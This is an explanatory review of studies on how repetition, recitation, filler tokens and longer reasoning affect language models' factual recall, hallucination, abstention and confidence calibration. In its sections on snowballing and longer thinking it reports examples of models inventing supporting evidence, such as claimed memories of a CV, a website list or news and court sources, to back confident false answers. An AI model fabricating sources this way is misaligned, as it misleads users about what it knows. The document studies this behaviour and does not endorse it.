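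A model might copy more because it can't solve a problem, which would make the copying a symptom of failure. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern among problems with equal numbers of steps, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. They also found that in correct answers, a larger share of the copied text came from the relevant numbers. Five of the six other models showed the same difference.

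A training experiment by Fang and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They rewarded models for correct answers and for copying relevant text, and penalized them for copying irrelevant text. These models scored up to 4.6 points higher on average, with shorter reasoning, than models rewarded only for correct answers. Because the rewards and penalty were combined, the results don't show how much each contributed, but they suggest that choosing what to repeat matters more than repeating a lot.

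Asking for line numbers is a lighter way to make a model return to the text. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues have a model name the character who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish, and cite the line saying that Stuart is vegan. They report that citing evidence helps models reason, but that models can also answer correctly without citing the right lines. The gap between correct answers and correctly supported ones widened when the text contradicted the model's stored knowledge. A correct answer about a document is therefore weak evidence that the model took it from the document.

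### Why better reading is not better recall

The name list tests reading without recall, because the 25th name is in the prompt and stored knowledge wouldn't help a model find it. The rise in accuracy from 21% to 97% therefore comes from better use of the text in the prompt. The same is true of any gains on reading-comprehension passages and most math problems.

It is less clear whether gains on multiple-choice exams come from reading or recall. In one question that Leviathan and colleagues use, the model must pick which of four combinations is a mixture rather than a compound, and one option is oxygen and nitrogen in air. A model needs some stored chemistry to answer, but it needs the same chemistry whether the options come before or after the question. Repetition helped more when the options came first, and that additional gain must come from reading. The smaller gain with the question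 first could come from reading or recall, but even there the model only has to recognize the right answer, not produce it.

Repeating the prompt does not consistently improve accuracy on broad knowledge tests either. Widjaja and colleagues tested full repetition on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. It lowered Qwen's accuracy from 62.5% to 60.3% and Gemma's from 74.0% to 72.9%, and raised Llama's from 54.1% to 54.8%. Qwen gained 3.5 points on medical exam questions, which may be because they usually describe a patient at some length and so leave more for a second reading to improve.

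Repeated text can also override stored facts. In an experiment in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a prompt contained a false statement about a capital city that the model had memorized correctly. One extra copy of the statement was enough to make models of every size tested favor the false capital in 85–97% of cases. This is a failure of honest recall if the user wanted the real capital, though it is correct behavior if the user wanted the model to follow the text. (Whether models also come to rate a repeated claim as true is the subject of a later section.)

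*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) did measure closed-book recall directly. It tested five models on 500 questions from each of three datasets, with each question appearing once, three times or five times. The table shows the closed-book results, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Question once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
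| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 44% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 34% | 35% |

Across all five models, stating the question five times in the prompt instead of once raised average accuracy by less than 1 point. The two strongest models hardly changed. This would be expected with causal attention, because a short question comes immediately before the answer, and the model can already draw on the whole question when it reaches the last word.

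Shaier and colleagues found no significant effect of repetition (p = 0.70), but their test pooled all the models and all four prompt formats, so it could easily miss a gain in one model. With repetition, Llama 3.1's closed-book accuracy rose from 24% to 30% on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Its accuracy over all 1,500 questions rose by nearly 4 points, which is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, but this was the largest of five results. A small model may misread a complicated question the first time, and a second reading could help it retrieve the right fact.

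Another condition in the same study tests the reading account by placing the question both before and after a passage, so that the model can process the passage with the question already available. Accuracy was about the same as with the question only at the end. A model evidently doesn't need a second pass to extract a name or date from a short passage. The large gains come from tasks such as counting through a list or comparing options, where the model has to work through the text before it can answer.

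None of these studies of prompt repetition reports the model's stated confidence, its calibration or how often it abstained. Shaier and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, so a reply naming three candidates would pass if one of them was right. Llama's extra correct answers could therefore come from facts it had stored but missed the first time, or from longer replies and fewer refusals to guess. Comparing repetition with a prompt that asks for a best guess would help distinguish these explanations.

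## Reciting related facts before answering

Recitation gives the model new text to work from, unlike a second copy of the question. Researchers proposed it in 2022 as a prompting method, and current models often do much the same on their own when they reason before answering. Recitation raises accuracy on closed-book questions. Part of the gain comes from the recited facts, but extra tokens help even when they contain no facts. Recitations that include a false fact lead to wrong answers more often.

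### Recite, then answer

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called RECITE, in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. They compare the model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π in a closed-book exam. The student has probably never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may have memorized 3.14159 26535 and can count along it. Similarly, a language model learned to continue ordinary text, and an exam question seldom resembles the text in which the fact appeared. Reciting a passage first brings the task closer to what the model practiced in training.

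The method has two steps:

1. The prompt shows a few questions, each with a passage that supports the answer. The model then writes a passage of the same kind for a new question.
2. That passage goes at the top of a second prompt, which asks for the answer.

When a question requires facts from two articles, the model recites a passage on each, and the second passage can build on the first. Sun and colleagues also had the model recite 20 different passages per question, answer from each one, and choose the most common answer.

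With this vote, recitation improved all four models tested. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, OpenAI's Codex rose from 31.5% to 35.8% and Google's PaLM from 25.8% to 28.7%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the open models UL2 and OPT gained 4.7 and 3.1 points.

The gains on TriviaQA depended on the vote. Sun and colleagues report that with a single recitation, UL2 answered 45.7% of the questions correctly and OPT 42.6%, both about 3 points lower than with no recitation. They drew each passage at random from the model's likely ones, so its single most likely passage might have done better. Still, the plain prompt got only one try at each question, so the vote itself may explain part of the improvement. The comparison on HotPotQA is fairer because a step-by-step prompt also got 20 tries and a vote. Recitation beat it by about 1 point in two models and by nearly 3 in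 PaLM.

UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when its recited passage included the right answer, and 21% of the time when it didn't. Codex scored 49.3% on Natural Questions with the correct Wikipedia passage in its prompt, 13 points more than with its own recitations. Sun and colleagues warned that if the model recites wrong facts in the first step, it can't detect the error in the second and will tend to give a wrong answer.

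### Models that already reason

A recitation prompt adds less when a model has already been trained to reason before it answers. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested RECITE on two Qwen models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B has no such training and reasons only when the prompt asks it to, while Qwen3-8B has a built-in reasoning mode. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of single-fact questions.

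| Model and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct answer | 28.7 | 51.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step prompt | 28.3 | 51.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recitation | 34.8 | 57.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 30.8 | 50.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, built-in reasoning | 33.8 | 60.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, recitation | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.5 |

For the older model, recitation helped on all three sets, while a general instruction to reason had no effect. For the newer one, recitation did better than direct answers but no better than built-in reasoning overall, scoring higher on one set and lower on two. It did better than built-in reasoning on three of the four sets whose questions combine several facts. Ying and colleagues list recitation as an alternative to built-in reasoning, so these figures don't show the effect of combining them.

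These tests weren't purely closed-book, because every method also received up to ten short statements retrieved from a database, such as a link between a person and a place. Ying and colleagues removed any statement that named the right answer, but the rest could still cue the model's recall or narrow down the possible answers.

Reasoning helps without such cues too. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared normal reasoning with a condition in which they forced the model to leave its reasoning trace empty. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1% and Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41.4% to 55.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than 1 point, perhaps because it has stored too little for reasoning to find. Ma and Hewitt also found that adding the words "think step-by-step" raised scores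 on factual questions by a further 0.8 points on average, though it did not help three of the four models on math. They infer that training on math and code leaves models with reasoning habits that aren't the best ones for recall. (Training a model to recite better comes up in a later section.)

### Counting one right answer among many

Reasoning helps models answer questions like "Who is the author of this book?", which is odd because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off, so stored knowledge stays the same in both conditions. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates to ask about manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses. The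 researchers drew 100 answers per question in each mode.

Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, developed the standard estimate of it for computer programs, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. If a model gives *n* answers to a question and *c* of them are right, then

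pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no right one. A model's score on a test is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and is right once. Its pass@1 is 5%, which is ordinary accuracy. For pass@10, the fraction of 10-answer subsets with no correct answer is C(19, 10) / C(20, 10) = 1/2, so the score is 50%. Its pass@20 is 100%. All three scores come from the same 20 answers, 19 of which are wrong. A programmer can run all 20 programs to find the one that works, but someone who asks a factual question usually has no such test and gets one answer.

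According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the formula requires that the answers be independent draws and that *n* be fairly large compared with *k*. But Gekhman and colleagues let *k* go as high as *n*, which is 100. When *k* is 100, a question scores 1 if any of its 100 answers was right and 0 otherwise, so one lucky guess counts as much as 100 correct answers.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, often by more at large *k* than at small *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at large *k*. But in math and programming, models with reasoning training usually stop outperforming the original model at large *k*, which suggests that the training mostly raises the probability of answers the original model could already produce. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that for factual questions, reasoning lets the model produce answers it would otherwise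 almost never give.

Breaking a question into parts doesn't seem to explain the improvement. About 900 of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and the researchers found no sign that the rest benefited more. But with only about 100 complex questions, they could have missed a moderate difference.

Another weakness of pass@k as a measure of recall is that it rewards variety. If the answer is a year, a model that guesses a different year each time will soon hit the right one. Every reasoning trace is different, so reasoning could widen the range of guesses as well as improve them. The EntityQuestions templates reduce this problem because they have so many possible answers. For example, 100 random guesses at the name of someone's spouse would rarely include the right one. Accuracy on single answers also rose, which variety alone can't explain.

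### Extra tokens as room for computation

Each token a model writes before its answer gives it another round of computation, which could help regardless of the token's content. This is known as the computational buffer effect.

Gekhman and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason, replaced its reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from the filler text. Accuracy with the filler was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

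Some of the improvement might come from having reasoning mode on rather than from the length of the trace. If the model saw more examples with reasoning than without during training, it might do better in that mode even when the trace is useless. To test this, the researchers ran a version with "Let me think." only once. The long filler consistently beat the single sentence, so the extra tokens do contribute.

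In their illustration, the question is what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the single sentence. One example is weak evidence when the wrong answer is only a year off, but it shows that a trace can help without containing any relevant fact.

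More filler isn't always better. The researchers varied its length and summarized the results in a single figure,

Ω = Σ *k* × (relative gain in pass@k) / Σ *k*, for *k* from 1 to 100.

On SimpleQA Verified, Ω rose with some fluctuation until the text was about 2,048 tokens long, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. No length did as well as real reasoning. But Ω gives about half its weight to values of *k* above 70, so it mostly reflects whether the right answer appears at least once in many attempts.

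On a single attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with its real reasoning, compared with 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. The comparison is rough because the real-reasoning figures leave out 25 and 39 questions, respectively. Still, meaningless text in reasoning mode apparently produced most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, and the advantage of real content appeared mainly over many attempts.

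Other researchers have found that filler helps with factual questions, though only in recent models. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that models released before 2024 gained nothing from it. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that chain two facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", without letting them write out any reasoning. Counting from 1 to 300 first raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well, so a repeated prompt may help on such questions partly by giving the model more tokens to compute on.

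Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside a model as it processes filler text in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Adding 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help at all, as expected, because causal attention prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

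They then copied the hidden states of the filler dots from one question into a second question that had the same number to add but asked for a different fact. In 13% of cases, the model gave the answer to the first question outright, so the dots' hidden states evidently contained something about the fact.

It is less clear that the dots helped the model find the fact. In questions that asked for the sum of two facts, Brauer and colleagues could often read both facts from the hidden states even when the final answer was wrong, but the sum was missing. The filler may therefore help mostly with combining facts. Gekhman and colleagues' questions rarely require combining facts, so their filler result is better evidence about recall, though it comes from a single model.

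### What the recited facts contribute

When Gekhman and colleagues read the reasoning traces, they found few logical steps. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described searches it would run, and recalled facts related to the question. The researchers suspected that recalling these facts makes the right answer easier to produce, an effect they called factual priming. It resembles spreading activation in psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

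To separate the facts from everything else in the trace, they processed each one in several steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every complete factual statement. It skipped names on their own, plans and remarks about the question.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had chosen, which could be a different one.
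4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again from the remaining list. In one version the list replaced the reasoning trace. In the other, reasoning was off and the list appeared in the prompt.

A list of facts also adds tokens, so each version had a control with filler of about the same length. For the prompt version, the filler was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." repeated.

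In both versions, pass@k was considerably higher with the facts than with the filler. A short list of facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as the full trace with far less text. The third step left in statements that mentioned the answer in another context, which might have served as hints. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter, with reasoning off, that removed every statement mentioning the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still clearly helped more than the filler.

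One example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the statements about the other nine. Given those nine statements and no reasoning, the model again named Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

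Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, a summary for general readers, describe the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up". The list also rules out nine wrong answers, including Prithvi, and turns the question into one about who comes next in a sequence, much like reciting the digits of π. Facts about a book's publisher or setting would not lead to its author so mechanically, so the Nepal case probably overstates how well the method works. The gains on EntityQuestions, where ordered lists help little, are better evidence that looser associations also improve recall.

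Variety also complicates this comparison, because each of the 100 traces supplies its own facts while the filler hardly changes between attempts. Different facts could push the model toward different guesses, which would raise pass@k at large *k* even if no single list made the right answer much more likely. Giving the model the same list of facts in all 100 attempts would show how large this effect is.

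### When a recited fact is false

A recited fact comes from the same weights as the answer and can be just as wrong. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, checked the reasoning traces of six open models against web sources. On TriviaQA, 27% to 46% of the sentences in the traces contained a false fact, depending on the model. The models retracted some of these later in the trace. False facts also appeared in traces that ended in the right answer. In one illustration from the paper, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after considering that the mountain might be in Arizona and 3,000 meters tall.

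Gekhman and colleagues ran a larger audit to see whether false facts accompany wrong answers. For each question, they took all 100 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces and had another copy of the model check every extracted fact with a web search. A trace counted as clean if all its facts were correct and as hallucinated if at least one was false. They left out traces that stated no facts or whose facts the search could not confirm or refute.

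| Test | Right answers after clean traces | Right answers after traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Because the extraction had already removed statements of the answer itself, a wrong answer did not automatically count as a false fact.

These gaps exaggerate the effect of false facts, because a model that knows little about a topic tends to get both the facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those where every trace succeeded or every trace failed. They plotted the success rate of the hallucinated traces against that of the clean ones and fitted a line. They argue that the slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86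 on EntityQuestions.

That suggests a much smaller effect than the table does, and even this estimate may be too large. Some of the success rates are based on as few as ten traces, so they are noisy. Noise in the horizontal-axis variable flattens a fitted line, which would pull the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The average difference between the two rates would be a safer measure.

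It is also unclear whether reciting false details causes wrong answers. A model might, for example, lean toward the wrong author early in its trace and then recite false details that fit that choice, in which case the mistake would have caused the false details. Researchers could test this by inserting a false fact into an otherwise accurate trace and measuring how often the answer changes.

The checking had weaknesses too. The researchers instructed the search model to mark a statement as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some obscure but true facts probably counted as false. They checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but that is a small sample. If one in ten "incorrect" verdicts were mistaken, a random sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about a third of the time.

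On SimpleQA Verified, 58.6% of the clean traces ended in an answer that was not correct, even though every fact the search had checked was true. A reader who verified the recitation and found no errors would probably trust the answer more, but true facts about a topic don't prove that the model has stored the fact in question.

### Choosing among recitations

If traces with true facts lead to better answers, a system could generate several traces and keep only those whose facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues simulated this selection with the answers they already had.

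| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state facts, all of them true | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Requiring the trace to state some facts accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on SimpleQA Verified and about half on EntityQuestions. Checking whether the facts were true added only 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

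Those last points also depended on the web, because a copy of the model with a search engine found the false facts. The model did not recognize them on its own. A system that can search could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues see more promise in using such checks during training, to reward models for traces whose facts pass, but they haven't shown that this works.

The experiments on filler, recited facts and false facts all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their relative effects could differ in other models. Among the three models in the study, the weaker ones gained more from reasoning, relative to their scores without it, so the effect may be smaller in newer and stronger models. However, Calderon and colleagues found that even Gemini 3 Pro could recall some of its stored facts only with reasoning.

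All of these scores measure correctness. Gekhman and colleagues did not report how confident the model was or how often it declined to answer, so part of the rise with reasoning could come from a greater willingness to guess. (A later section covers whether longer thinking makes models more confident in wrong answers.) In their simulation, traces that stated no facts led to fewer right answers than traces that did. This suggests a test of honesty that needs no web search. A model could check whether its trace states any facts and treat their absence as a reason to say "I don't know". The simulation dropped those traces and drew an answer from the others, so it doesn't show whether abstaining at that point would prevent more wrong answers than right ones.

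## When repetition raises confidence in a false answer

A model that goes over its own text can repeat a mistake as easily as a fact. This could make confabulation worse in three ways. A long attempt at recall might end in a confident error where a short one would have ended in "I don't know". A model might favor an answer because it gave that answer before. A statement might also seem true because it has appeared several times. The evidence is strongest for a model's preference for its own answer and weakest for the effect of repeated statements.

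### False claims that defend an earlier answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number is prime, one whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and one whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models opened with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%.

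After a wrong answer, the models usually wrote a false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered "Yes" when asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, and it named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked about Hale in a new conversation, it correctly said that he went to Bowdoin, so it had stored the right fact but contradicted it after answering "Yes". GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing.

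The 87% recognition rate may be too high. In the prime-number set, "no" is the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to every follow-up, so a model with a general tendency to say "no" would appear to recognize its mistakes. The other two sets don't have this problem, because the models' mistake in those sets was to say "yes". Only the senator set tests stored facts, and telling the models to think step by step before answering removed every error on it. Most current models reason before they answer, so such errors matter less than they did in 2023.

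A similar pattern appears in longer answers that state many facts. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that Qwen3 models were more likely to make a false claim straight after another false claim than after a true one. The ratio was 1.08 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 for one with 8 billion. The larger model made far fewer mistakes overall. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 50% and 80% after a false claim, an increase of about 21 percentage points for the larger model and 6 for the smaller.

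False claims could also cluster because some parts of a topic are more obscure than others. Chakrabarti found the same pattern when looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In another experiment, adjusting the model's token probabilities reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. But the adjustment used a stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

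### Longer thinking and fewer abstentions

The largest study of thinking length and factual errors is Zhao, Hooi and Ng's *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Test-time scaling means giving a model more computation per answer. The researchers tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions: 800 from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Most of the models have a setting for how long they think. To make the others think longer, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped thinking.

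The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those models declined over 80% of the questions when given it.

Accuracy mostly stayed flat as models reasoned for longer. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. Doubling the budget from there brought no further gain.

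The error rate changed more. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the other models showed no consistent trend.

Every response is right, wrong or an abstention, so if accuracy stays flat, any additional errors must replace abstentions. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by comparing answers to each question. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on SimpleQA, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at low effort. The reverse happened in Grok-3 mini, where 93.1% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions. Longer thinking affected these models' willingness to answer much more than their ability to recall facts.

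One trace from gpt-oss-20b shows how an abstention can turn into an error. The question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. The answer is 1993. At low effort, the model considered several years from 2009 to 2014, wrote that it was uncertain and abstained. At high effort, its reasoning went like this:

1. It tried 2008 and 2004, and noted that it wasn't sure.
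2. It wrote that AAAI had recognized him "maybe in 2005".
3. It claimed to remember reading a sentence that announced the 2005 award, and put the sentence in quotation marks.
4. It supposed that his CV had an entry for 2005, and later claimed to remember his name on the AAAI website's list for that year.
5. It wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that answer.

The model could not check a CV or a website. It had also written early on that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which ruled out the correct year.

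Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no search tool, invented support in the same way when asked what bond Jeffrey Epstein was released on in July 2006. The bond was $3,000. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model ran out and abstained. With 512 tokens, it wrote that CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents all confirmed a figure of $2 million.

Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They report that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared later in tokens. Most of the added length came after that point, as the model kept returning to the answer, often with invented details.

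The traces can't show that this repetition caused the confidence. High effort might make the model more likely to answer, with the repeated guess as a side effect. Another experiment gives some support to the idea that repetition matters. Five models answered each question from scratch up to 15 times, and the most common response became the final answer. Errors fell in all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mostly because the models abstained more. So more computation doesn't always produce more errors, and it may matter whether the model is building on its own earlier guess. The comparison isn't exact, because voting also filters out one-off guesses.

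### Why some thinking helps and more does not

Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts, but they compared thinking with no thinking, while the experiments above compared short thinking with long. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with thinking off and at its shortest setting. The table shows the percentage of SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly and incorrectly.

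| Model | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |

About 480 tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its errors. Moving from low to high effort then raised the error rate by 9 points, back to roughly its level without thinking, with little gain in accuracy. A fairly small amount of thinking seems to be the most useful for this kind of question.

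In their research on recitation, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most experiments. In that model's row here, thinking added about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, while abstentions fell from 58 to 30. Some of the improvement in recall that Gekhman and colleagues measured may therefore come from the model guessing more often. Their prompts were different, so the size of this effect in their experiments is unknown.

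Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on what thinking can do. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and no pattern to reason from, like a stranger's birthday. Then

P(no right answer) ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*,

where *I* is the amount of information about the right answer in the model's weights. Thinking can't increase *I*, because every token of the reasoning trace comes from those same weights. If the model never saw the birthday, *I* is 0, and with 365 possible dates it must fail to give the right one at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (A random guess would fail 99.7% of the time, so the limit is a loose one.)

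The limit applies to facts a model lacks and doesn't prevent it from recovering facts it has stored. It also doesn't determine whether a model that lacks a fact will guess or abstain, which is the behavior that changed in the experiments.

More thinking does help when the model can also get new information. On 200 hard research questions, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more thinking and a search tool, and its error rate fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by over 10 percentage points.

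Later studies only partly support the finding that longer thinking increases errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models near the limits of their knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones. But a larger thinking budget didn't raise the hallucination rate, and gpt-oss-20b did better at medium effort than at low. The comparison is rough because that model often hit the token limit at medium and high effort.

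*HalluWorld* (2026) tested newer models in a simulated grid world. GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every thinking level, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 7.2% without thinking and 7.7–8.1% with it. The test shows little about recall, though, because its facts come from the simulation.

Thinking can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B changed 9.4% of answers to factual questions from wrong to right and 8.1% from right to wrong. The balance was similar in the larger Qwen3 models, but on math problems thinking was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Some of these changes would happen even if the model answered twice in the same mode, so the net gain of about 1 percentage point is more informative than either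 figure.

Training may explain why long thinking so often ends in an answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on questions that have no answer. Training alone can't explain why the same model abstains less at high effort than at low effort, because its weights are the same at both settings.

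The broader claim that better reasoning makes models less factual remains unproven. Yu, Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) and found no matched comparison in which an intervention improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability.

### Rising confidence and hidden warning signs

A model can also become more confident without changing its answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every reasoning depth. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so a model's calibration error equals its confidence. This error rose as reasoning got deeper, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high reasoning.

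*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a larger effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model estimated how confident experts were in statements from the UN climate panel, and overestimated by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with 384 tokens of thinking. On a second set of scientific judgments, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. But this measures how certain the model thinks a scientific finding is, not its confidence in its own memory.

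The effect doesn't hold for every kind of question. On tasks with several correct answers, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence and better calibration. Perhaps searching for more solutions reveals how many the model had missed, which can't happen when a question has only one answer, such as the date a person won an award.

If confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike, software that uses low confidence to detect errors will miss more of them. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's token probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. On the MMLU exam, step-by-step reasoning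 raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4% but lowered its AUROC from 71.8% to 64.2%. The model assigned high probability to nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones.

Some of this is expected. By the time the model picks an option, it has usually named one in its reasoning, so the last step is close to copying. Reasoning also corrects the easier mistakes, and the model may have been confident about the remaining ones from the start.

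Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detection methods on three question sets and a summarization task, covering 768 combinations of model, prompt, method and scoring. Reasoning made detection worse in 440 of them, or 57%. That is only modestly above the 50% expected by chance, and detection improved in many settings.

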